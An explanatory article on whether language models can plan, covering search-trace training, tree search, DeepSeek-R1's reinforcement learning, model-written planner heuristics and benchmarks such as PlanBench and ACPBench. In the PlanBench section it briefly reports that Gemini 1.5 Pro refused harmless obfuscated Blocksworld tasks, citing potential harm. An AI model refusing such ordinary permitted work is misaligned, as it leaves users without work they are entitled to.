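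The comparison is good evidence that showing models mistakes and recoveries helps. The model did not simply copy one of the 12 strategies, and after further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved some problems that none of the strategies had solved. But by the paper's count of the options at each step, Countdown with four numbers has only 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 ways to play it out, and an ordinary program can check them all almost instantly.

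The plans these models write are not guaranteed to be correct. The models can make arithmetic mistakes in the trace (about two per problem, in Gandhi and colleagues' case) or break the rules of the search algorithm, as the small maze models described earlier did. The main drawback is that the output gets much longer. Lehnert and colleagues' traces made it 10 to 100 times longer, and they warn that the length may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. A user would recognise the search immediately from the trace's rigid format, unless the developer hides the trace, in which case the user sees only a delay.

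### One chess model, two kinds of search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same base model to test search in external code and search in the model's own text. They trained the model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can also write out the position after a move. It has the same architecture as Google's Gemini models but cannot hold a conversation, because it was trained only on games.

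For external search, the team put the model inside a Monte Carlo tree search. A program stored the tree, while the model supplied the moves, the values and, except in Hex, the resulting positions, so the search didn't need a chess engine for the rules. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about three-quarters of the available game points.

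| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Average seconds per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not reported |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 |

The best version was rated 286 points higher than the model without search, but took 12 minutes per search. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, was rated 3474 at its highest setting with two seconds per move. Schultz and colleagues caution that their ratings for the searching versions are not accurate, because the scale comes from fast games that these versions are too slow to play. It is much more certain that search improves play than by how much, since more simulations helped in all four games.

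For internal search, the team trained the same model further on search trees written out as text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how far ahead to look, and the model writes the whole tree and its chosen move in one run. In a test on 5,980 positions, the tree had the requested shape 99.6% of the time. The model played better with larger trees, up to four moves per position and two levels of lookahead beyond its first evaluation. In one position it initially preferred a pawn move, but after writing out the replies it switched to a capture, the only winning move.

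A language model can carry out a useful search in its own text, at least after training designed for that. How far this extends beyond games is uncertain. The training values for chess came from Stockfish, so even the version "without search" had learned from the results of millions of searches. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation, where no engine can be used to judge which of two replies is better, remains an open question.

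### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took a route that needs neither recorded searches nor an engine. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details for a first version, R1-Zero, which learned purely by the answer-checking procedure described earlier. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and an attempt could earn one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its trace and answer in the right format. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each attempt's reward *r* with the other attempts at the same question:

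advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct. The rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

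R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, which the developers call an "aha moment". They hadn't written any of this behaviour into the reward. This doesn't establish that the model is searching, because a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Science News that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

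The finished R1 combines this method with others. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started again with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, DeepSeek also used models trained to predict which answers people prefer, and a safety model that checks the trace as well as the answer.

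DeepSeek had also tried tree search, and lists it among the unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the supplement to the Nature paper. Using a method similar to AlphaZero's, the developers divided answers into steps, used a value model to guide a search over them, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results, hoping that each round would improve the next. They give two reasons for the failure. A chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, whereas a language model can continue a text with any of more than 100,000 tokens, and when the developers limited the branching, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. They also struggled to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning reliably, and without one the models did not keep improving from round to round.

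DeepSeek's developers still thought that tree search could improve answers at the time of use, given a value model that already works. Research on using it in training has also continued. *DeepSearch*, presented at ICLR in 2026, builds Monte Carlo tree search into this kind of reinforcement learning, on the grounds that ordinary sampling misses important lines of reasoning and that improvement stalls after thousands of training steps.

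Any search R1 does happens in its trace or its activations, and its answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. Most of the computation is done by the developer during training. Late in R1-Zero's training, each step involved 512 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens, or as many as 34 million tokens, and training took 10,400 steps in all. R1 must also generate a long trace for every question a user asks. Because R1 is open-weight, outsiders can run it on their own computers with no search code around it and confirm that it still reasons at length and gets the answers. They can't check this for a closed model.

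### Having the model write the planner

A model that is unreliable at planning may still be good at programming. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for one component of a classical planner, the *heuristic*, which is a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the PDDL domain, two example tasks, heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes.
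2. It writes 25 heuristics in Python, each in response to the same prompt.
3. A planner tries all 25 on training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most.
4. The planner uses that heuristic on every later task in the domain, without calling the model again.

The planner runs a *greedy best-first search*, which always explores the state with the lowest estimate. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of a misplaced one. In Sussman's task, the estimate is 1 if the hand puts B on C first, because only A is then out of place. The estimate is 3 if the hand puts A on B first, because B is out of place with A on top of it. The planner therefore explores the state with B on C first, which is the right order, and finishes the tower two actions later.

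The search applies only legal actions and stops only at the goal, so every plan it finds is valid, even if the heuristic is poor. A poor heuristic can still make the search too slow to be practical, and the planner can miss a solution if the heuristic wrongly gives a solvable state an infinite estimate.

With R1's heuristics, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, many of them far larger than the training tasks. The largest Blocksworld task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. The best of six standard heuristics in Fast Downward solved 324, even though Fast Downward is written in C++ and runs much faster than the Python planner that used R1's. A leading method that learns heuristics from training tasks solved 371. But R1's lead over the standard heuristics comes entirely from two of the eight domains, Blocksworld and Spanner, which involves collecting tools to tighten nuts. In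 the other six domains, R1's heuristics solved 237 tasks and the best standard one solved 250.

Using the models for all the experiments cost about $7. Once the heuristic exists, planning needs only an ordinary computer. A user would notice nothing unusual except perhaps a wait when the system is given a new domain, because R1 took five to seven hours to write the heuristics for each domain. Anyone with the heuristic's code can read and test it, which is much easier than interpreting a model's activations.

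Other researchers have had models write larger parts of the planner, and the guarantee weakens as the part grows. In earlier work by Michael Katz and others at IBM, which Corrêa and colleagues discuss, a model writes the function that lists the possible next states and the test for the goal. If the model gets a rule wrong, the planner will produce invalid plans. Models have also written complete programs that solve every task in a domain without search, but puzzles like Sokoban have no known simple strategy for such a program to follow.

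Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that the field is moving towards model-written planners. They describe both one-shot plans and hybrids with limited external search as "unsound and incomplete by their very nature". A loop with a good verifier is in fact sound, but they are right that it can miss plans. Their stronger argument is that developers can check a generated planner once and then run it on thousands of tasks with little compute, whereas the other approaches call a model for each new task.

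*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) has a model repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics and keeps the versions that solve more tasks or solve them faster. The resulting heuristics beat the best hand-made ones across a range of domains, including domains they were not tailored to. Finding the shortest plan, rather than just a valid one, requires an *admissible* heuristic, meaning one that never overestimates the remaining cost. A search such as A\* can then prove that no shorter plan exists. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) uses models to write code that produces admissible heuristics, and *LeanPlan* (2026) adds proofs of admissibility. On their own, the strongest models still produce plans that are longer than necessary. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), three of them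 solved every puzzle but used on average between 8 and 13 more moves than needed.

### Planning in the model, or a model in a planner

Training on search records and reinforcement learning both aim to teach the model itself to plan. After training, the developer can delete the search program or the answer checker, and whatever ability the model has acquired remains in its parameters. The verifier loop and tree search use the model as one part of a planner and leave its own planning ability unchanged. Model-written heuristics move planning further outside the model, since the finished planner contains code the model wrote but not the model itself.

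Only a planner outside the model can guarantee a valid plan, and only if its rules are correct and it can check the result. Training the model to plan doesn't guarantee one, but it works on problems whose rules nobody has written down, if the skill carries over from the training problems.

Developers can also use one approach to build the other. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest training models on the plans that pass their verifier, which would move some of the loop's ability into the model. In the opposite direction, R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, wrote better heuristics than DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without that training (373 tasks solved, compared with 283). A search used only in training leaves no code in the finished product, so someone with full access to the servers would see a single model writing text and would need the training records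 to learn that a search had been involved.

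## Whether models produce valid plans

Testing whether a model produces valid plans requires only tasks and a verifier, and scores have risen quickly. In September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of a set of small Blocksworld tasks, but no ordinary model reached 5% when the names in the tasks were changed. In 2026, a reasoning model from Google solved more tasks than the best classical planner in the same comparison, and its score dropped only slightly when random strings replaced the names.

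### What a sound test needs

Plans that read well often contain an impossible step, so a program has to judge them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives the model each task in English, then uses a PDDL description that the model never sees to check whether each action is possible, whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any plan exists. The paper argues that a success rate alone hides too much, because an agent can reach its goal after an illegal action, and a failed run may have broken a single precondition or come nowhere near the goal.

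Their own results come from older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but show how much the set-up matters. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time and any impossible action ended the run, none scored above 40%. Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could look up the task, write the whole plan and then carry it out, but the agents mostly acted without checking the current state.

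The tasks also have to be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks date from 2022 and are public, so they may be in the training data. A generator can produce new tasks in seconds, and the training data can't contain their exact wording. It may still contain very similar tasks, especially if the tasks are small, since five blocks have only 501 arrangements.

Obfuscation guards against a different problem. Familiar names may prompt familiar answers. A drop in the score after obfuscation shows that the model relies on names, but the model could be either reciting or reasoning. A cook would also make more mistakes with a recipe whose nouns and verbs had been replaced by random letters, even without ever having memorised a recipe. A score that barely drops is more informative, because it's hard to recite a plan for a domain you can't identify.

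In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld, which leaves the shortest plans unchanged. The model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no predicates renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. It wrote more garbled and impossible actions but never refused a task. However, they limited its output to 2,048 tokens, which left it little room to work out what the new names meant.

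Running a classical planner on the same tasks shows how hard they are. If the planner solves all of them in under a second, a model that solves 98% has done no better than existing software on a laptop. A score of 65% is strong if the planner runs out of time on a third of the tasks. Finally, the test needs some tasks with no solution, mixed in with solvable ones so that a model can't do well by calling everything impossible.

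### PlanBench in September 2024

PlanBench's best-known set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. About a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared it with ten ordinary models ("LRM" is the paper's term for a reasoning model).

| Tasks | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
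|---|---|---|
| 600 standard tasks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Same tasks, unrelated words as names | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Same tasks, random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |
| 110 longer tasks, ordinary names | not reported | 23.6% |

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the best score of the ordinary models on the standard tasks. On the version with unrelated words, most of the ordinary models solved nothing unless the prompt included a worked example. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, citing potential harm. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the dictionary for turning the unrelated words back into Blocksworld terms. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine two steps should have translated the task and then solved it as usual, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of the tasks.

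The random strings were used in case o1-preview had learned the list of substitute words, which had been public for two years. Its score did fall further, to 37.3%, but this was still far above any of the ordinary models' scores.

Longer tasks lowered o1-preview's success rate more than unfamiliar names did. These tasks had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions each, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Part of the drop may have come from a limit OpenAI seemed to have set on the early version's hidden reasoning tokens. Running o1-preview cost $42 per 100 tasks, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard tasks, under every naming, in a fraction of a second each.

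The set has since become too easy. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, mid-2025) still found that the best of nine models solved only 63.4% of its tasks. But *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated, without help from a planner. Plain GPT-5.4 did much worse on the same sets, so not every newer model scores near 100%.

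Long reasoning traces seem to account for much of the improvement on obfuscated tasks. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 92% of 300 Blocksworld puzzles and 18% of the obfuscated versions. QwQ-32B, a much smaller open-weight reasoning model, did well on both, but its correct solutions to the obfuscated puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

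### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, first published in November 2025 and revised in 2026 with newer models. The 360 new tasks come from eight competition domains and involve up to 477 blocks or 470 lift passengers. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools.

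Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 planning tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. With random strings in place of names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. GPT-3.5, from the family behind the original ChatGPT, solved none.

Results differ greatly between domains, which the totals do not show. The table shows results from the first version of the study, which used the established planner LAMA as its baseline. LAMA trades plan quality for speed, and renaming does not affect it.

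| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (robots painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (lift passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
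| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (parcel delivery) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved about the same number of tasks overall, but only because GPT-5 did better in Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. The Rovers and Spanner domains would therefore lead to very different conclusions about which planner to use.

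Several of the models' plans in the first version of the study had more than 500 actions, and the revised version includes one with 1,729. If each action had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being impossible, a model would finish a plan of that length less than a fifth of the time. Plans this long tend to repeat themselves, which makes them easier to produce than their length suggests, but they are still hard to reconcile with the error rates in LeCun's argument.

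The comparison counts tasks solved, not the hardware, time or money used to solve them. In the first version, LAMA had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Their experiments cost about $9 with R1 and $100 with GPT-5. GPT-5 always answered within half an hour, but R1 took longer on a handful of obfuscated tasks and got all of them wrong. The researchers describe language models as orders of magnitude less efficient than specialised planners and don't suggest replacing planners with them. For someone with a clean PDDL file and limited time, the 245 to 234 result is not a reason to switch.

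### Whether recall explains the scores

The models can't have recalled whole plans for hundreds of new tasks, some with hundreds of objects, but they could have recalled methods. Obfuscating the tasks with random strings doesn't rule this out on its own, because a model that still recognises Blocksworld can put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks from there.

Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning for signs that it recognised the obfuscated domains, and found that it had recognised four of the eight. If recognition had kept its score from falling further, the model should have lost far more tasks in the four domains it did not recognise. Its net loss was seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in one and from 141 to 134 in the other.

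This is the best evidence so far against the recall explanation, but it has weaknesses. A model might recognise a domain without this showing in its trace, particularly if the trace Google returns is only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's net loss of nine tasks also hides larger changes in both directions. When the names changed, it solved 23 more tasks across four domains, including seven more in Blocksworld, and 32 fewer across the other four. Some of the gains are probably luck, since each task got only one attempt. Some may come from longer reasoning, because the model wrote substantially more of it on obfuscated tasks.

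Other models depend more on names. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were obfuscated, and R1 solved about 40% fewer, falling from 157 to 93. Familiarity with the domain may explain a good part of their standard scores. Even so, R1's 93 valid plans for tasks with random strings as names are far more than one would expect from Kambhampati's account of GPT-4.

A weaker version of the recall explanation is still possible. Gemini may have been trained on many generated planning tasks, with varied names, and learned a general way of handling PDDL. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't disclose how far their training data overlaps with such tests. But most people would say a model can plan if it has a general way of solving new planning tasks from their rules, however it learned to do so.

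### How a valid plan can come about

A high score on new tasks shows that a model's valid plans weren't flukes, but it doesn't prove that the model looked ahead.

In the Spanner domain, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. An agent walks along a one-way route, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. Picking up every spanner on the way solves any task in the domain, so a model that finds this rule doesn't need to search. LAMA gets stuck because its estimates don't account for spanners wearing out. It treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts, and by the time the search reaches a state that shows otherwise, the agent can't go back for more. GPT-5's perfect score could therefore come from applying one rule 45 times. Finding such a rule is a different ability from comparing alternatives, and whether it counts as planning is partly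 a matter of taste.

*From Pixels to BFS: High Maze Accuracy Does Not Imply Visual Planning* (2026) tested models on mazes shown as pictures. GPT-5.5 solved 96% with medium reasoning effort and 92% with low effort, but 15% with reasoning switched off, so its accuracy depended heavily on written reasoning. The scores don't show whether the model used that reasoning to trace a path through the picture or to convert the picture into a grid of symbols and search it square by square.

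### A planner's smaller questions

One way past the finished plan is to ask a model the questions a classical planner has to answer along the way. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, wrote 1,040 such questions from 13 domains. There are eight types, including these:

- *Applicability*: list every action that is possible now.
- *Progression*: list what an action would make true and false.
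- *Action reachability*: name an action that can never become possible, or state that there is none.
- *Landmarks*: name a fact that every valid plan must make true at some point.
- *Next action*: name an action that brings the goal one step closer.

Kokel and colleagues report much worse results than Corrêa and colleagues do. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model overall, scored 89% on progression and 80% on next action but only 44% on applicability. No model scored above 13% on action reachability. Kokel and colleagues conclude that models lack "even the most basic capability" of identifying which actions are possible.

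R1 scored only 5% on applicability, yet it wrote valid plans for 157 large tasks. This is partly because the applicability test requires a complete list of the actions possible in a given state, and one missing or extra action scores zero. A planner needs the complete list because it may have to try every action on it, but a model writing a plan needs only one good action at a time. When incomplete lists with no invented actions get partial credit, o1-preview's score rises from 44% to 57%.

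The study's set-up probably explains more. Kokel and colleagues capped most answers at 1,000 tokens, but R1 routinely writes several thousand before it answers. R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3, its relative without reasoning training, on six of the eight question types, as you would expect if the cap cut off its reasoning. They also described the tasks only in English, and adding the PDDL raised V3's average from 39% to 47%. The newest models they tested were o1, R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS, so the study doesn't contradict findings about GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

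Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the same questions to ask whether planning is one ability at all. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

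Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model that is two points above the difficulty on one and two points below on the other has a probability of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1.

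The researchers chose names for the abilities once they had seen which questions depended on each. *Operational reasoning* means working out whether an action is possible and what it changes. *Structural enumeration* means working out what can and can't happen across all the states a task allows. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and longer traces, but structural enumeration hardly changed.

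They then tested this reading by giving the model the complete set of reachable states. On questions about which facts can ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 70% with that set in the prompt. It scored 35.4% when it had to write a program to work out the states itself, mostly because its programs described the task wrongly. Whenever a program did enumerate the states correctly, the model answered correctly.

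The evidence for two abilities is moderate. Modeling two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions about unseen answers from 84.7% to 86.1%, and applicability fits the scheme badly because it was hard on both scales. The choice of models is a larger weakness. Huang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters and state that they left out systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A trend that is flat in this range may not stay flat in models many times larger.

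### Shortest plans

Finding the shortest plan is usually much harder than finding any plan, because the planner has to rule out every shorter one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on this in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. In their main test, with towers that grow in height and number, the model found the shortest plan for 16 of 33 tasks. LAMA solved 7 within its 60-second limit, and an A\* planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none.

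The language model beats the classical planners at what they usually do best, but the tasks are unusually easy. The blocks named in the goal all start in different towers, so the model can uncover each one separately and then stack them. In the smallest task, the goal is to put one block on another. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, and moving each of those to the table takes two actions. The final move takes two more, for a total of 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. A short program using the same method would write the shortest plan for every task in the main test in well under a second. A\* fails because it searches without this shortcut, trying to rule out the alternatives.

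Bohnet and colleagues partly tested this by putting two important blocks in each tower. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for 5 of 50 tasks. Its other valid plans were mostly a quarter to a third longer than necessary, which suggests that it had been relying on the simple recipe. The researchers also write that the model "perfectly tracks" the optimal cost as the number of important blocks grows, but their appendix reports valid plans for only 14 of the 43 tasks in that test, 9 of them optimal.

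When the tasks were reworded as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, Gemini 3 Pro still found many shortest plans. In the main test it solved 14 of the 33 tasks in this form, including several large ones that it had failed as Blocksworld. This is good evidence that it wasn't relying on the Blocksworld vocabulary, but weaker evidence of optimal planning, because the shortcut also works in the graph version.

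Outside such special cases, classical planners are still better at optimal planning, as Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge. The sliding-puzzle results described earlier also suggest this, since strong models solved every puzzle but used many more moves than necessary.

### Goals that can't be reached

Unsolvable tasks have been the weakest area throughout. Kambhampati's group created such tasks by adding an impossible condition to an ordinary goal. For example, adding "C on A" to Sussman's goal of A on B and B on C would require a circular tower. You can see that this is impossible without searching through any states, yet o1-preview recognised only 27% of these tasks as unsolvable. In another 19% of cases, it returned a dot or an empty plan with no explanation.

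With random strings, the model recognised only 16 of the 100 unsolvable tasks and called 69 of the 600 solvable ones (11.5%) impossible. About four in five of its "impossible" verdicts were therefore wrong. By contrast, the older models in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study almost never gave up on a solvable task, but they recognised an unsolvable one in only 8.9% of attempts.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models on a related kind of problem, including cases where no arrangement satisfies everyone's preferences. GPT-5.2 mostly handled these cases with 10 participants but became unreliable with 30. Some models answered "no solution" much more often on the larger problems, apparently because they had stopped working on them. When the prompt no longer offered "no solution" as an answer, most models stopped detecting impossible problems.

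Getting better at writing plans may not make a model better at recognizing when no plan exists. A model can guess a valid plan, and a verifier can quickly confirm it. To establish that no plan exists, the model needs either an argument that covers every state the task allows or a search through all of them. That is close to what Huang and colleagues call structural enumeration. Corrêa and colleagues counted only plans that passed the verifier, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks don't show how it responds when a task has no valid plan.

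## Whether the written reasoning is a search, and whether it decides the answer

Planning scores don't show how a model found its plans, but a reasoning model's trace often reads like a search in which the model tries one option, abandons it and tries another. Researchers have to test separately whether the trace has the structure of a search and whether the answer depends on the trace.

Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, treat a reasoning trace as a search tree written out as a line of text, in which the model extends a partial solution, drops it if it fails, and backtracks. *ReJump* (ICML 2026) instead records the order in which a model visits the steps of a problem, with a jump wherever it backtracks or checks something. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, think these models search poorly. They found that the models took invalid steps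 and repeatedly explored the same possibilities, and that performance fell sharply as problems became more complex.

### Search trees from a board game

The four-in-a-row study by Chen and colleagues addresses both questions. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces wins. The researchers avoided chess and Go because models may have memorised a lot about them. The game is still far too big to search completely. It has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the same game to test patients with brain injuries.

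Full traces were available for fourteen models, with a total of 9,696 traces from 1,092 games. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the possible moves it mentioned. The first level contains the moves the playing model considered, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on.

Using one language model to interpret another could introduce errors, so a person also transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of cases and usually differed by a single move in the rest. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of all cases. GPT-5 made more mistakes at deeper levels, but it added moves about as often as it missed them, so it probably didn't make the searches look shallower than they were.

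The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves across models, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had put human players at 4 to 6. The comparison is rough because the human figure was inferred by fitting a search program to people's moves, and those people had played for hours. Collins and colleagues report in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) that beginners look ahead much less, so language models may resemble people who have just learned the rules.

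Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, depth made no measurable difference, though with only 14 data points they could have missed a modest effect.

### Two ways to choose from a tree

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. They gave every position *s* a score, *h*(*s*), by counting useful patterns such as three in a row with room for a fourth, subtracting the opponent's patterns and adding a bonus for central pieces. The *myopic* formula looks only at the position immediately after each candidate move:

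V(*s*) = *h*(*s*)

The *full-tree* formula uses *h* only where the written search stops, and works backwards from there:

- V(*s*) = *h*(*s*) if the trace goes no further
- V(*s*) = the highest V among the next positions, if it is the model's turn
- V(*s*) = the lowest V among the next positions, if it is the opponent's turn

Suppose that a trace considers two moves. Move A lines up three pieces, but one of the opponent's replies blocks the line and creates a serious threat. Move B achieves less but is safe. With made-up scores:

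| Move | Score right after it | Scores after the opponent's replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 or 3 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |

The myopic and full-tree formulas both make a move's probability proportional to e^V, where V is the value the formula assigns to that move. The myopic formula gives A a 95% chance, while the full-tree formula favours B and gives A less than 1%.

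The myopic formula fitted better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models that produced enough usable trees. On turns where the two formulas disagreed, the myopic one alone predicted the language model's move 1,236 times, and the full-tree one alone did so 512 times. Those 512 turns could mean that models sometimes act on their lookahead, perhaps when a win or loss is close.

A third formula mixes the two:

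V(*s*) = (1 − γ) · *h*(*s*) + γ · (the highest or lowest V among the next positions)

It is the myopic formula at γ = 0 and the full-tree formula at γ = 1. In the example, it gives B the higher value when γ exceeds 0.375. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model, but this might have been because *h*, which comes from research on human players, is inaccurate for the deeper positions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns. The best-fitting γ was then zero for 10 of the 13 models, but 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, which is high enough to favor B in the example. The overall result still holds, though it may not hold for every model.

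The trees did help predict moves. A formula that ignored them and scored every legal move did worse than the myopic formula. But some of this advantage came from the researchers excluding turns where the model played a move that wasn't in its tree.

### Deleting parts of the trace

Prediction alone can't show that a trace affects the answer, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the move it discussed and how far ahead the reasoning went. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model the rest as if it were its own reasoning, and made it answer without reasoning further. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so that the model couldn't copy it. Removing only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves.

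| Also removed | Moves changed, chosen branch | Moves changed, largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs about first moves only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| All except paragraphs about only first moves or only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The answer depends on the trace. When the discussion of the chosen move was removed, the models often played a different move. Restoring the paragraphs that discussed only first moves brought back nearly all the original choices, and also restoring the opponent's replies added almost nothing.

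This is strong evidence that the models don't reread their lookahead when they answer, but weaker evidence that the lookahead never mattered. A paragraph concluding that "(2,4) is the strongest move" mentions only a first move, so it would go back into the trace with the others. Yet the model may have reached that conclusion because of the replies it had just considered. A stricter test would delete the lookahead before the model wrote its conclusion and let it continue from there. The myopic formula's success suggests that the conclusions would mostly stay the same, because conclusions based on deep lookahead should have produced different moves.

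Ignoring the lookahead may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that models might do so because they track the board less reliably the further ahead they look. They note that they studied only one game. Sokoban would be a useful comparison, because lookahead matters more when mistakes can't be undone.

### More reasoning and better results

The same study contains evidence that written search is useful. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same parameters. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play. The result shows that extra reasoning improves play, but the deeper branches may not be the cause, because a longer trace also gives the model more room to read the board correctly and notice threats.

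Models can learn to use written lookahead. The DeepMind chess model described earlier, which was trained on search trees, played better when it wrote deeper trees. General reasoning models have mostly been trained on whether their answers are correct, which does less to teach this skill.

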